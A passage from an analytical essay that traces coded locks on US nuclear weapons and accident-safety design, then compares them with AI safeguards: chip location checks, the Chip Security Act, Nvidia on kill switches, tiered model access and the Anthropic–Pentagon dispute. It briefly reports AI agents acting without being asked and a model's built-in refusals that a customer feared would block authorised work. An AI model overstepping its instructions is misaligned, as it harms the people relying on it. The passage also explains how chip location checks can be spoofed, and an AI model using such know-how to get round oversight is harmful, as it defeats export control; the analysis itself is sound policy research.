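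Stein and Feaver also describe what became of Wiesner's fourth objective. In a passage that Bellovin reproduces, they explain that a lock can be defeated by picking it or by going around it, and that designers considered the second harder to prevent. In 1961, scientists at Livermore began working on a weapon that would disable itself if anyone tampered with the lock, and by 1964 they had shown that the idea worked. Kennedy therefore signed the order some time before full protection against seizure was available.

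Feaver's *Guarding the Guardians* (1992) examines civilian control of nuclear weapons more generally. It distinguishes between the president, who has the legal authority to order their use, senior officers whom the president has authorised to use them without asking, and junior officers who physically hold them. Declassified documents mentioned by Bellovin confirm that presidents did delegate some of this authority.

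Feaver's distinction matters for the view that Kennedy's order was meant to control American commanders, because a lock affects the two groups of officers differently. If Norstad's headquarters held the code, the lock would restrain junior officers, but a senior officer there could still use any authority the president had given him. Kennedy could have taken that authority back by canceling the delegation or keeping the code in Washington, but his order did neither.

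Feaver also distinguishes the message that authorises the use of a weapon from the code that unlocks it. An officer willing to act without authorisation can use an unlocked weapon, but he also needs the code to use a locked one, so his superiors no longer have to rely only on his obedience. Locks therefore increased control over American units, whether or not that was why Kennedy chose option V.

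### Evidence that could settle the question

The most useful evidence would be the rules on who held American units' codes. If American squadrons could keep their own codes in peacetime while a higher headquarters held the allied squadrons' codes, the locks on American weapons were probably there mainly for appearance. If American units also had to wait for a code from above, someone wanted to restrain them. Wiesner left the choice open, but Lemnitzer's fears and the communications study suggest that officials were at least planning to make American units wait.

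Equal treatment can prevent resentment only if the allies know about it, so we would expect officials who cared about uniformity to have told allied governments that American weapons were getting the same locks. They could have done so in the briefings the Joint Chiefs were preparing for NATO's council and for selected officials in allied capitals, which covered subjects including weapons safety and command and control. If the instructions to the briefers emphasized the locks on American bombs, that would support the diplomatic explanation.

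The choices officials made about which weapons to lock are another test of their motives. If they wanted to restrain American commanders, they would have been reluctant to drop American weapons from the programme when money or equipment ran short, and would have gone on to lock weapons that had no allied counterpart. Officials who wanted uniformity would have cared most about American squadrons that worked beside allied ones, and could have dropped the carriers from the programme. The interest in a Minuteman link supports the explanation that they wanted to restrain commanders, but it came fourteen months after the order, and officials may have found new reasons for the locks by then.

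A paper arguing for option V over option III or IV, written in the eight days between Wiesner's memorandum and Kennedy's order, would be better evidence than any of these. Uniformity would be the better explanation if the paper came from Rusk's State Department and discussed German or Italian feelings, while control would be the better explanation if it came from McNamara or Bundy and discussed commanders who were cut off or under attack.

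Without such a paper, each explanation fits a different part of the $13.2 million better. Uniformity better explains the locks for American squadrons on the Continent, because officials were arguing for it in the same weeks and had reportedly already acted on that argument with the hydrogen bombs. Control over American officers better explains the locks for the carriers, and it is the only one of the two that Wiesner presented to Kennedy as a purpose of the locks.

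## Where the locks went after 1962 and how accident safety was improved

American bombers on airborne alert were carrying the bombs that fell on Spain in 1966 and those that burned on the Greenland ice in 1968, so Kennedy's order for NATO's weapons did not cover them. A comparable effort to protect weapons from accidents began only in 1968, and the engineers who led it used devices other than coded locks.

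### Which weapons received coded controls

In March 1963, the National Security Council's *Assignment of Highest National Priority to Project PAL* (1963) made the NATO locks one of the government's most urgent projects. Sandia worked quickly, and according to Stevens, conversion kits were available to air force units with custody of missiles about seven months after the Atomic Energy Commission released the money.

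The first locks were awkward to use because troops had to open them on the ground, before committing the weapon to its target. The batteries and chargers were also unreliable. Two Sandia engineers went to Europe to deal with the faults, and Stevens thinks their presence helped calm strong resentment among the military.

Two of their colleagues, Don Cotter and Leon Smith, had gone earlier to help American officers set up a system for managing the codes and releasing them once the president gave his authority. This is some evidence that units did not keep usable codes on site in peacetime. Stevens doesn't say whether American units had the same rules as allied ones, so this account does not show whether the locks on American weapons were meant to restrain American officers.

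The end date of the work in Europe is less clear. The Atomic Energy Commission had expected to finish the full programme in August 1964, but the deputy secretary of defense was still writing to Bundy about changes to the installation that July. In 1974 Secretary of Defense James Schlesinger found that a variety of tactical nuclear weapons still had no locks. Some of these may have been outside Europe, so his finding does not prove that Kennedy's order had not been carried out.

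The order of installation fits a concern with control better than a concern with accidents. Sandia's technicians fitted locks at bases in Europe while Strategic Air Command's bombers kept flying with nuclear weapons aboard, even though weapons in the air were the most exposed to crashes. But the order is weak evidence of whom officials wanted to control, because Kennedy had chosen both American and allied weapons for locks at the same time.

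The next candidate for a permissive link was the Minuteman missile. In August 1963 officials postponed deciding whether to give it one until they had considered a feasibility report, according to the Department of Defense's *Permissive link for Minuteman* (1963). What they decided afterwards is disputed. The history of coded controls on Strategic Air Command's bombers is even less well documented. The navy's submarine missiles had no such locks for decades.

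Two later crises resembled the ones that had worried Holifield's committee. In one, in the summer of 1974, Turkey invaded Cyprus and came close to war with Greece. Both countries had American nuclear weapons on their soil. A coded lock would have made a bomb hard to use if it was stolen from its American custodians, but some of the weapons that Schlesinger found unlocked may have been at Greek or Turkish bases.

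In July 2016 part of the Turkish armed forces tried to overthrow the government. The attempt resembled the colonels' revolt that Agnew had raised as a possibility in 1960, and the United States was widely believed to be storing bombs at Incirlik, an air base in southern Turkey. Neither crisis is known to have tested a lock, so they help explain why someone would want locks on weapons abroad but are not evidence of how well the locks work.

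### The Minuteman code of eight zeros

In January 2004, Robert McNamara told Bruce Blair, a former Minuteman launch officer, that he had personally seen to the installation of the Minuteman locks and still thought them essential for preventing an unauthorised launch. Blair replied that Strategic Air Command had installed the locks but had set the combination to eight zeros, and that everyone knew it (Blair, 2004, *Keeping Presidents in the Nuclear Dark*). The launch checklist required crews to make sure that nobody had dialled in any digit other than zero. McNamara said he was "absolutely shocked and outraged".

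In 2014 the air force denied the story to Congress, saying that eight zeros had "never been used to enable or launch" a Minuteman (quoted in Blair 2015). Enabling a missile meant unlocking it so that it would accept a launch command. The denial need not contradict Blair, since a code can remain on a panel for years without anyone using it to fire a missile.

Blair answered by citing the air force's manuals. The 1973 manual specified that "under normal conditions" the eight code wheels would be at zero. The launch checklist had no step for entering a code, and a crew member only turned a switch beside the wheels. This suggests that zero was not just a resting position that the crew would replace with a real code when the order came. The checklist of March 1978 did include a step for entering a code.

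According to Strategic Air Command's official history for 1977, the command that year removed the enabling code from the launch control centres and installed new panels, which needed a code that would arrive with the launch order. The passage that Blair quotes from the history does not give the old code, but it confirms that the crews had it. This is good evidence for Blair's main point, that the old panel did not restrain the crews. The evidence that the code was eight zeros comes from the manual and the memories of former crew members.

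*The secret code is 00000000* (Bellovin, 2004) explains that the Minuteman panel controlled the launch of the missile and was not a permissive action link, which is part of the weapon itself and sits behind a tamper-resistant barrier. Someone who took the warhead off its missile would have bypassed the panel, though he would still have had to defeat the warhead's other safety mechanisms. The all-zero code is therefore not evidence that the locks on NATO's weapons failed. Bellovin was not particularly surprised by the code, because the Pentagon worried a great deal that a faulty control might stop it from using its weapons.

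Blair and Bellovin both link the 1977 change to an article that Blair published that year with Garry Brewer, which warned that terrorists might seize a launch centre and urged the government to activate the locks. The command's history attributes the change to cost-cutting. The air force wanted to save money by having fewer launch crews work more frequent shifts, and it proposed to let one crew member sleep while the other stayed on duty. This weakened the rule that two people must watch each other, so the command needed a technical control to compensate. The article may have added pressure, but the command's history is a source closer to the decision.

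If Blair is right, people who do not want a control can defeat it without removing it. Strategic Air Command ran the control centres, and in Blair's account it worried less about an unauthorised launch than about a code that might interfere with an authorised one. It could accept the equipment, leave its crews as free to launch as before, and let the secretary of defense believe the code restrained them. The code restrained them only once the command had its own use for it.

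Locks in Europe could have failed in the same way if custodians had known the codes. Sandia's help with the codes was a partial safeguard, because people outside the units knew how the system was supposed to work.

### Palomares, Thule and the criteria of 1968

On 17 January 1966 a B-52 carrying four nuclear weapons collided with its refuelling tanker near Palomares in southern Spain. The high explosive in two of the weapons went off when they hit the ground, scattering plutonium. The Americans shipped about 1,400 tons of soil and vegetation home, and on 7 April they recovered another of the bombs from the sea.

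Two years later, on 21 January 1968, a B-52 crashed on the sea ice about 11 miles from the air base at Thule in Greenland. Fire destroyed all four of its weapons. The clean-up took four months and removed 237,000 cubic feet of contaminated ice, snow and water. According to *The Enhanced Nuclear Detonation Safety Theme* (Wolfgang, 2012), contamination in earlier accidents had never spread beyond the military base involved. The United States ended airborne alert the day after the Thule crash.

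Neither crash caused a nuclear explosion, and a coded lock would not have prevented the damage that did occur.

The Defense Department then set numerical limits. On 14 March 1968 Carl Walske, who chaired the committee through which the department dealt with the Atomic Energy Commission, sent the Commission new requirements for future weapons. Before launch or arming, the chance that faulty components would cause a nuclear detonation was not to exceed:

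- one in a billion over a weapon's lifetime, in normal storage and operation;
- one in a million for each accident, such as a crash or a fire.

The previous requirement had been one in a million, but it was unclear what the figure applied to. According to Stevens, Walske saw that if it applied to each of about 10,000 US weapons, a critic could multiply the two numbers and announce a one in 100 chance of an accidental nuclear detonation somewhere in the stockpile. No official could have defended that. With a limit of one in a billion for each weapon, the same calculation gives one in 100,000.

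Wolfgang treats the limits as a response to Palomares and Thule. Stevens's dates fit Palomares better, because Walske's discussions with Sandia began in 1967, before the Thule crash. Walske also wanted to change the old figure because he worried about how it might look. The limits concerned faulty components, not people, so a lock that stopped a deranged custodian would not have helped a weapon meet them.

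A second change the same spring tightened the rule for high explosive that goes off at a single point. Designers had accepted a chance of about one in 1,000 that a detonation at a particular point would produce a nuclear yield. They put the chance of a detonation at exactly that point at perhaps one in 1,000 too, so the combined chance was one in a million. Under the new rule, the chance of a yield above four pounds of TNT could be no more than one in a million once a detonation had occurred, whatever point it started from.

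### Strong links and weak links

Walske told the Commission that he did not expect the limits to make new weapons slower or more expensive to develop, which turned out to be optimistic. In July 1968 Sandia set up a department for safety in weapon design, led by Stevens. He had asked for about half a dozen technical staff and two years' funding, and he promised himself that they would either make weapons safer by orders of magnitude or disband.

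One early project, Crescent, tried to design a bomb that would survive almost any accident without even its high explosive going off. The engineers found that the bomb would have to be several inches wider and correspondingly heavier, which the air force was unlikely to accept. They had more success with the electrical system. They built an arming switch that needed a particular sequence of pulses, whereas the one in the Goldsboro bombs worked on an ordinary 28-volt current.

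By the 1970s this work had grown into a general approach to electrical safety, which Wolfgang describes in three parts. First, a metal barrier keeps stray electricity away from the arming and firing circuits. Power can get in only through a "strong link", a switch built to keep working in an accident and to stay off until it receives the right signal.

Second, engineers choose a signal unlike anything the weapon might receive by chance. They would not use 440-volt current, for example, because it is a common commercial supply. Third, the weapon contains a "weak link", a part that is essential for firing and fails early in an accident. In a fire, the weak link should be ruined while the strong link is still keeping current out, so that the weapon cannot fire once that barrier gives way.

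Engineers would have needed tens or hundreds of thousands of switches to show by testing that a switch would fail only once in a million accidents. Instead they put two separate safety systems in series, each meant to fail in no more than one in 1,000 accidents. Together they meet the one-in-a-million limit only if they do not share a weakness that a single fire could expose.

### The slow refitting of older weapons

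New designs did not make weapons already in service safer. By the end of 1973 Robert Peurifoy, Sandia's director of weapon development, had reviewed the stockpile and concluded that the bombs carried by aircraft posed a high risk. He proposed refitting four types with the new safety system.

He first met opposition inside Sandia, where two vice-presidents successfully argued against asking for a refit. They said that new weapons would eventually replace the old ones, that the money would be better spent on research, and that the request would suggest Sandia's earlier work had been imperfect.

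Peurifoy and his superior, Glenn Fowler, took the case to Washington anyway. In a letter of 15 November 1974, Fowler recommended that the government retire or refit seven types of weapon and replace four more over the next decade. Until then, he wanted aircraft to stand on Quick Reaction Alert with these weapons only where national security absolutely required it.

In Stevens's view, officials mostly delayed by asking for detailed studies of each weapon. Don Cotter, who had helped introduce the NATO locks, now held Walske's old post at the Pentagon. He reportedly became angry when he visited Sandia and saw an exhibit of weapon parts damaged by fires and crashes. Sandia kept showing the exhibit, which about 5,000 people had seen by 1990.

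Stevens helped build the case for the refit and sympathised with it, so his description of the response as delay may be unfair to officials who wanted to check Sandia's claims. But the Defense Department and the Commission's successor did not approve a joint study of the whole stockpile until May 1975, and weapons without the new system stayed in service during the study. Congress was still examining the safety of American nuclear weapons in December 1990, sixteen years after Fowler's letter, when a panel of the House Armed Services Committee under the physicist Sidney Drell gave its report.

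### Whether the locks delayed accident safety

| Years | Coded locks and launch codes | Protection against accidents |
|---|---|---|
| 1962–1964 | Kennedy orders locks for NATO's weapons, and the government gives them the highest priority. Officials defer a decision on Minuteman. | Two bombers carrying nuclear weapons crash in the United States in 1964, with little effect on weapon design. |
| 1965–1968 | Sandia completes its research on advanced locks and shelves it for lack of a customer. | The Palomares and Thule crashes occur. Walske sets numerical limits, and Sandia creates its design safety department. |
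| 1974–1990 | Schlesinger finds tactical weapons without locks. Strategic Air Command removes the launch code from Minuteman control centres. | Fowler asks for older weapons to be refitted. Officials study the stockpile, and the Drell panel reports. |

The locks came about six years before the improvements in accident safety. One possible explanation is that officials who wanted control put money and talent into locks instead of into preventing accidents.

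The best evidence for this is a change in Sandia's organisation. When the locks went into production, the division responsible for the safety of weapon systems added a section to handle them. Later in 1963 the division's head, Del Olson, moved the whole division to lock work. Stevens took on system safety in that year's reorganisation, so that work continued, but for another five years no group at Sandia had the job of designing safety into weapons. Stevens recalls no particular concern among Sandia's weapon developers after the 1964 crashes about how their hardware behaved in accidents.

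Congress paid for the NATO locks with a supplementary appropriation, not from a safety budget, so the locks do not seem to have taken money from work on accidents. The end of atmospheric nuclear testing and McNamara's cancellation of weapon projects had also freed many Sandia engineers, and advanced development grew from perhaps 10 or 15 per cent of Sandia's research to more than 40 per cent. Some of the engineers who went to work on locks could have worked on accidents instead, but there is no sign that anyone had asked for this and been refused.

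The timing is a bigger problem for the explanation that work on the locks held back accident safety. Sandia had finished its advanced lock projects by the end of 1965, so we would expect the safety work to have picked up soon afterwards, especially given the accident at Palomares. But it didn't pick up until mid-1968.

People who complained about safety at the time did not blame the locks. In the mid-1960s Tom Brumleve, a safety specialist at Sandia's Livermore branch, wrote a paper called "Let's Get Serious About Nuclear Safety", which compared the small number of people working on safety with the much larger number working on reliability. Sandia withdrew the paper. In Stevens's account, the vice-presidents who opposed the refit in 1974 did not mention locks either. In 1975 the Joint Chiefs began a study that concentrated on use control and left detonation safety to the joint study already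 under way, so by then officials could attend to both.

Work on locks may even have helped prevent accidents. The lock began as a safety device. The motion sensors that Sandia was fitting to other weapons did not work for demolition charges, because soldiers carry these to a site and leave them there. Don Wilkes, a Sandia engineer, invented a switch that responded to a series of electrical pulses instead. Smith and Cotter showed it to Agnew in 1960, and Agnew saw that it could also stop people without the code from using a weapon.

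The safety switch of the late 1960s also needed a series of pulses. Stevens thought safer weapons would come from technology that the laboratories had developed in the mid-1960s, when locks were one of Sandia's main projects, but he does not say that the switch's designers copied the lock. Two of the six specialists he recruited had worked on use control. Smith, who had promoted the lock, also supported Peurifoy's proposal for safety switches that needed a unique signal.

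Sandia nevertheless kept the locks and the safety devices separate. Both are switches that stay open until needed, but they should close at different times. A safety switch should close as late as possible, ideally after the weapon is on its way to the target. A lock's switch should close soon after the order arrives, so that the weapon is ready. A single switch would have served one purpose at the expense of the other. After Palomares, Livermore proposed a device that would have served both purposes, and Jack Howard of Sandia urged the government to think carefully before combining them.

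The military's wish to keep weapons ready better explains the delay. Blair (2014), writing about Schlosser's book, concludes that the perceived need for readily usable weapons overrode concern for their safety. The Defense Department admitted in its history of custody that quick reaction was not "by any means compatible" with protection against accidental detonation or launch. The wish for readiness had also led Strategic Air Command to neutralise its launch code.

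The B61-5 bomb, the first weapon with the new electrical safety system, stood on alert in Europe beneath ageing F-4 fighters that could not send the signal for one of its safety switches in flight. Stevens wanted the loading crew to send the signal from the ground when they entered the lock code, which he understood to be the latest practicable moment. The air force instead bypassed the switch when it loaded the bomb, so the aircraft stood on alert with one of the bomb's two safety features out of use.

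## AI safeguards that security agencies can use as instruments of control

Coded locks interested defence officials because the locks restrained people. Some AI safeguards also restrain people, and governments already want several of them for that purpose. An AI safeguard is a technical or procedural limit on what an AI system does or on who may use it. Checking that a chip is still in Malaysia and testing whether a model follows its instructions are both safeguards, but the first addresses smuggling and the second addresses model mistakes, so neither can replace the other.

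An AI accident is harm that an AI system causes without anyone intending it. It includes harm from a system that does something no person asked it to do, as AI agents did several times in 2026.

### Whom each safeguard restrains

The table groups the main safeguards by who or what they restrain. Each agency listed has a reason to want the corresponding safeguard as a means of control, though not all have asked for it.

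| Whom or what it restrains | Safeguard | Who would want it as control | What it does for accidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rival who steals a model | Protection of model weights | Counter-intelligence services, export-control officials | Little. It keeps the model from people who would run it without the developer's safeguards. |
| A foreign buyer of chips | Location checks and other controls built into chips | Export-control officials | A location check does almost nothing. A remote off switch could stop a system that was causing harm, but it could also go off by mistake. |
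| A customer who misuses a model | Tiered access, usage monitoring | Cyber-defence agencies, police | Some. Monitoring can reveal mistakes as well as crimes. |
| An operator who exceeds his authority | Usage logs, approval by a second person, limits on use | Senior commanders, inspectors, courts | Some. A second person may notice an error. |
| The AI system itself | Alignment testing | Defence ministries that need systems to follow orders | A lot, if the tests resemble real use. |

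A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training. Anyone who copies them can run the model on other computers and try to remove its safeguards. In January 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department office that runs American export controls, announced controls on advanced chips and some weights that developers keep private (*Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion*, 2025). That May, the Trump administration said it would rescind the rule.

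*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, a guide from the think tank IAPS, separates checks on where chips are, who has them and what they are doing. Checking what chips are doing comes closest to preventing accidents, because an inspector might notice a dangerous experiment. But IAPS defines all three checks as ways to find out whether someone has violated export controls. An inspector who looked only for violations could miss a dangerous experiment at an approved company.

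Customers and operators differ in their authority. A criminal who asks a model to write malware is a customer misusing it. An intelligence analyst who is allowed to use a model on foreign targets but uses it on his neighbours is an operator exceeding his authority. Usage monitoring could catch both. It could also show an engineer that an AI agent had started doing something nobody requested, so it serves both control and accident prevention better than most safeguards do.

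Alignment tests check whether a model does what its developers and users intend, including when it could do something else. A defence ministry has good reason to want these tests, since a disobedient system is useless to a commander. But a ministry could be satisfied with a model that reliably carries out a harmful order, which a safety researcher might count as a failure.

### How a chip can prove where it is

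The United States has restricted exports of the most advanced AI chips to China since 2022, but smugglers have often got around the controls. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that they took more than 450,000 advanced chips into China in 2024 and 2025, enough for one or two of the largest AI supercomputers of early 2026.

Typically, a shell company in a country not covered by the controls buys the chips and passes them on. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* describes how more than 8,000 chips, worth $300 million, reached Russia through an Indian pharmaceutical company within six months. Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, told the magazine that the Bureau of Industry and Security had no reliable way to know where chips went after their first export.

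A location check could give the Bureau some of that information. The most discussed method, as Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* explains, uses a "landmark server", a trusted computer at a known place. The server sends a signal, or "ping", to the chip, which answers with a cryptographic proof of its identity. The server measures how long the answer took.

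No signal travels faster than light, so the delay sets a maximum distance. If the round trip takes *t* seconds, the chip can be no farther away than *ct*/2, where *c* is the speed of light. A reply within ten milliseconds puts the chip within 1,500 kilometres. If the server is in Singapore, the chip could be in Kuala Lumpur but not in mainland China, which is more than 2,000 kilometres away. Signals in optical fibre travel at about two-thirds of the speed of light, so the chip is normally closer than this limit.

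A smuggler can slow the reply down but cannot speed it up, so a fast reply is good evidence that the chip is nearby. A slow reply is much weaker evidence of the chip's location, because the chip may be in China or may just have a poor connection.

The method can also fail if someone extracts the secret key that a chip uses to identify itself, because another machine in Malaysia could then answer for a chip in Shenzhen. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* therefore calls for methods that are secure against owners with a strong motive to lie. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, found pings more cost-effective than physical inspections, but thought the best system would probably add a few inspections.

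### The Chip Security Act

The House version of the *Chip Security Act* (U.S. Congress, 2025) would direct the Commerce Department to make exporters of advanced chips adopt a way of checking where the chips are. Chipmakers would have to notify the government if they suspected that a prohibited user had the chips. Bill Huizenga, a Republican congressman from Michigan, introduced the bill on 15 May 2025 with seven co-sponsors from both parties, and Senator Tom Cotton introduced a companion bill.

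Besides pings, the House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (July 2025) allowed periodic inspections and certificates from American companies that kept continuous control of their chips. Inspections matter for data centres with no internet connection, where a ping could not reach the chips. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO, 2026) expected the bill to add work for ten full-time employees at the Bureau, at a total cost of $12 million between 2026 and 2031.

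The bill's supporters have mainly argued that it would keep computing power from China. In a statement from the House Foreign Affairs Committee, the chairman of the House select committee on China praised it for "denying our adversaries access to computing power". FDD Action (2026), a national-security lobby group, endorsed the bill as part of an "arms race" with the Chinese Communist Party. *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* (Dorsey, 2026), a commentary for the conservative Heritage Foundation, also backed it.

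The CAIS Action Fund makes the same case for the bill in *The Chip Security Act*. The Fund is the advocacy arm of the Center for AI Safety, which is best known for warning that AI could cause human extinction. The Fund points out that American chips have turned up in the Chinese army's systems. It also rejects the claim that the bill would put an off switch in every chip, because the text cannot be read as requiring anything that hinders a chip's working, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". Geofencing would make a chip stop working outside a permitted area.

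The bill would therefore create a weaker control than a permissive action link. A stolen bomb with a closed lock will not detonate, but a smuggled chip would keep training models in Shenzhen even after the check revealed it was missing. The Bureau could investigate the seller and refuse future exports.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill on 26 March 2026, after smuggling cases. A week earlier, prosecutors had indicted a co-founder of Super Micro Computer, a server manufacturer, for allegedly diverting Nvidia chips to Chinese buyers. Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) reported a voice vote, but FastDemocracy's bill record, *Chip Security Act*, gives a count of 42 to 0.

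By July the Senate had put the measure into its version of the annual defence bill, along with the AI Overwatch Act, which would give Congress more say over chip exports, and the Match Act, which would press allies to stop selling chipmaking equipment to China. Beijing denounced the move as a threat to global supply chains (Chow 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

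Support grew again in November, after press reports about a relationship between Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, and an executive of Megaspeed, a Nvidia customer in Singapore that American authorities were investigating for alleged smuggling. US intelligence reportedly considered the Megaspeed executive a Chinese spy, which Beijing denied. Hakeem Jeffries, the leader of the House Democrats, promised to work to keep the chip provisions in the final defence bill. The Trump administration had discussed the measures with lawmakers but not endorsed them, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026).

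On 3 December 2026 the Chip Security Act was still pending. Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026) quotes Darrell West of the Brookings Institution, who thought Trump would have to sign almost anything in the defence bill because he wanted its money. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group The Alliance for Secure AI, gave a chance as high as 65 per cent that at least a couple of the chip measures would pass. He favours tighter rules, so his estimate may be optimistic.

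### Nvidia's refusal of kill switches

Nvidia designs most of the chips in question. In August 2025, its chief security officer, David Reber, set out the company's opposition to remote controls in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*. A kill switch would let someone disable a chip remotely, and a back door is a hidden way into it.

Reber argued mainly that a control able to turn off every chip is a single point of failure, because a hacker who found it could use it too. He compared such a kill switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the buyer's parking brake. Nvidia's processors run in medical scanners, air-traffic radar and traffic systems as well as in AI data centres. He also cited the Clipper Chip of 1993, an encryption device for which the American government would have kept a spare key. Researchers found serious flaws in it, and its existence made people trust the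 technology less.

This resembles the armed forces' worry in the 1960s that a coded lock might stop a weapon from working when it was needed. It is also a reason to think a kill switch could cause accidents. A faulty signal that shut down a hospital's scanners would harm patients even if nobody meant to send it.

The timing of Reber's post suggests another motive. Days earlier, the Cyberspace Administration of China had summoned Nvidia over the H20, a chip made for the Chinese market to comply with American export rules. The regulator claimed that American experts had revealed that Nvidia's chips could report their location and be shut down remotely. It demanded documents about the alleged back door, according to CPO Magazine's *Nvidia Denies Chinese Accusations of Backdoor “Kill Switch” in AI Chips*. MLex's *Nvidia defends GPU security again after China summons over alleged backdoors* (2025)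 also presents the post as a reply to the summons.

Nvidia therefore had to reassure Chinese customers while members of Congress were asking it to track its chips. Its engineering argument against kill switches may still be right, but the company had a large commercial interest in making it. The argument also applies less well to a location check that cannot turn anything off. Reber himself accepted optional software that the user controls.

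Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman from Illinois and a co-sponsor of the bill, said that Nvidia's representatives had privately told him of tracking, "yeah, of course we can do this", although they never put it in writing. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, had publicly called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Nvidia did not respond when MIT Technology Review asked it to confirm Foster's account.

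Nvidia then changed its public position. On 30 November 2026 it announced that it would require non-US cloud companies that specialise in AI chips to use Fleet Intelligence, a tool that lets customers verify the identity and location of their chips for the Bureau's audits. The tool already covered more than 100,000 chips. Nvidia also created a national security team.

Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence is a small program on the customer's servers, not a tracker or an off switch inside the chip, according to World Journal's *防走私 Nvidia加強AI晶片出口管控 靠這一招追蹤海外GPU流向*. Nvidia could therefore expand it without dropping its objection to hardware controls. The requirement is also narrower than the bill because it does not cover every foreign buyer.

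The next proposal in Congress would come much closer to a coded lock. Foster plans a bill for 2027 that would require each advanced chip to have a licence to operate and to verify it before connecting, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026). Depending on the design, a chip without a valid licence might do no useful work. IAPS had already described this sequence, in which regulators start with location checks and might later lock chips remotely or slow them down.

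Some controls limit who can use a chip remotely and need no change to the chip itself. Chinese companies can rent computing power from data centres abroad, so a chip can be where its buyer promised and still be used to train a Chinese model. The proposed Remote Access Security Act would let the Commerce Department regulate such rentals, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*. Nvidia has been asking cloud customers to guarantee that restricted companies will not use their chips remotely.

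### From "safety" to "security" at the government institutes

Britain and the United States both set up AI safety institutes in 2023 to test advanced models, and both renamed them in 2025. The institutes' work changed less than their names, but the new names are evidence of a shift towards securitisation, which means treating an issue as a threat to national security. Securitisation moves the issue to security agencies and justifies exceptional measures.

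In February 2025 the British government turned its AI Safety Institute into the AI Security Institute. Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, announced the change at the Munich Security Conference. The institute would focus on risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks and crime, not on bias or freedom of speech. It set up a team on criminal misuse with the Home Office, the ministry responsible for policing.

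The institute was already testing whether models could help people with weapons and cyber-attacks before the change. It also continued its research on how AI systems themselves behave. In Britain, at least, a body with "security" in its name could still fund work on accidents. In July 2025 the institute launched the Alignment Project, a fund of about £15 million for research into keeping advanced systems under human control.

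The American AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, dropped "safety" from the name without replacing it with "security", and presented the centre as a way to help American industry. But he also gave it security work, which included testing models for risks in cybersecurity, biology and chemical weapons, and examining foreign AI systems for back doors and hostile influence. That September the centre published an evaluation that compared the performance and security of models from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, with those of American models.

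An evaluation of a Chinese model can reveal a real defect, but it also helps the US government discourage people from buying a competitor's product. Tests for accident risk would apply equally to American and Chinese models, whatever their owners' intentions.

### One model with different safeguards

Developers have also begun to give different users different safeguards. Anthropic, an American AI company, released one model in two versions, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, so what the model will do depends on which version a customer is allowed to use. In September 2026, OpenAI similarly limited the full cyber features of GPT-6 Astra to a small group of testers, while the public version refuses advanced requests about hacking.

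Tiered access is closer to a coded lock than a location check is, because it withholds a capability from people who lack permission. But just as a coded lock doesn't stop a custodian who knows the code, tiered access doesn't restrain the people the developer has exempted, so the developer must rely on screening and monitoring to restrain them.

A government that wants to defend its networks has good reason to seek an exemption. Tiered access gives it the strongest hacking features and withholds them from criminals and foreign intelligence services. Tiered access does less to prevent accidents, because a well-meaning tester can still give an AI agent a careless instruction, and the resulting mistake can do more damage if the agent has full cyber features.

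### Anthropic and the Defense Department

In 2026 Anthropic and the Defense Department disagreed over a safeguard that restrained the department. Anthropic, which had a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million, refused to let the department use its model Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous lethal weapons. The department insisted that it, and not a supplier, should decide how to use technology it had acquired, as long as the use was lawful.

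On 27 February President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, designated the company a supply chain risk, a label the government had previously used only for foreign adversaries. Military contractors would have to cut commercial ties with the company. Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government’s Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation* reports that Judge Rita Lin in California provisionally blocked the measures in March and ruled for Anthropic on four of its five claims on 27 August.

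Lin called the designation "illegal and baseless". She found that the government had punished Anthropic for criticising it in public, and she cited an internal memorandum that raised the company's risk level because Anthropic had talked to the press. She also found that the department's risk assessment rested on a basic misunderstanding of Anthropic's technology. The company could easily have corrected this misunderstanding, but the department gave it no chance to respond.

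The department won the other case on 25 September, when the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., ruled two to one that the department could label Anthropic a supply chain risk under a different law (ETV Bharat, *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk*, 2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that Anthropic, by its own admission, builds restrictions into Claude that stop it from doing certain tasks. The department could reasonably fear that the company would change the model to refuse work the department considered necessary and authorised by contract.

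The majority had no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions" and did not dispute Lin's conclusions about the government's motives. It held that the legal test depended "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, dissenting, did not think the law treated a contractor's open and honest enforcement of its restrictions as a supply chain risk, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026).

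The department feared, much as the Chinese regulator did about Nvidia, that an American company could make a product stop working for a customer that depended on it. The strength of the department's case depends on what Anthropic could do after delivery. If both sides know about a limit in advance, a commander can buy another model for the forbidden task, but a change that the company could make without warning might disable a system in the middle of an operation. Lin and the appeals court differed most on that possibility.

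The September ruling lets the department keep removing Claude from its systems and bar contractors from using Anthropic's products in their work for the department. The ruling does not bar the rest of the federal government from using them. Anthropic said it was considering a further appeal.

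## Whether the nuclear case supports selling AI safety as control

Someone who wanted to turn the history of the locks into advice about AI could argue as follows:

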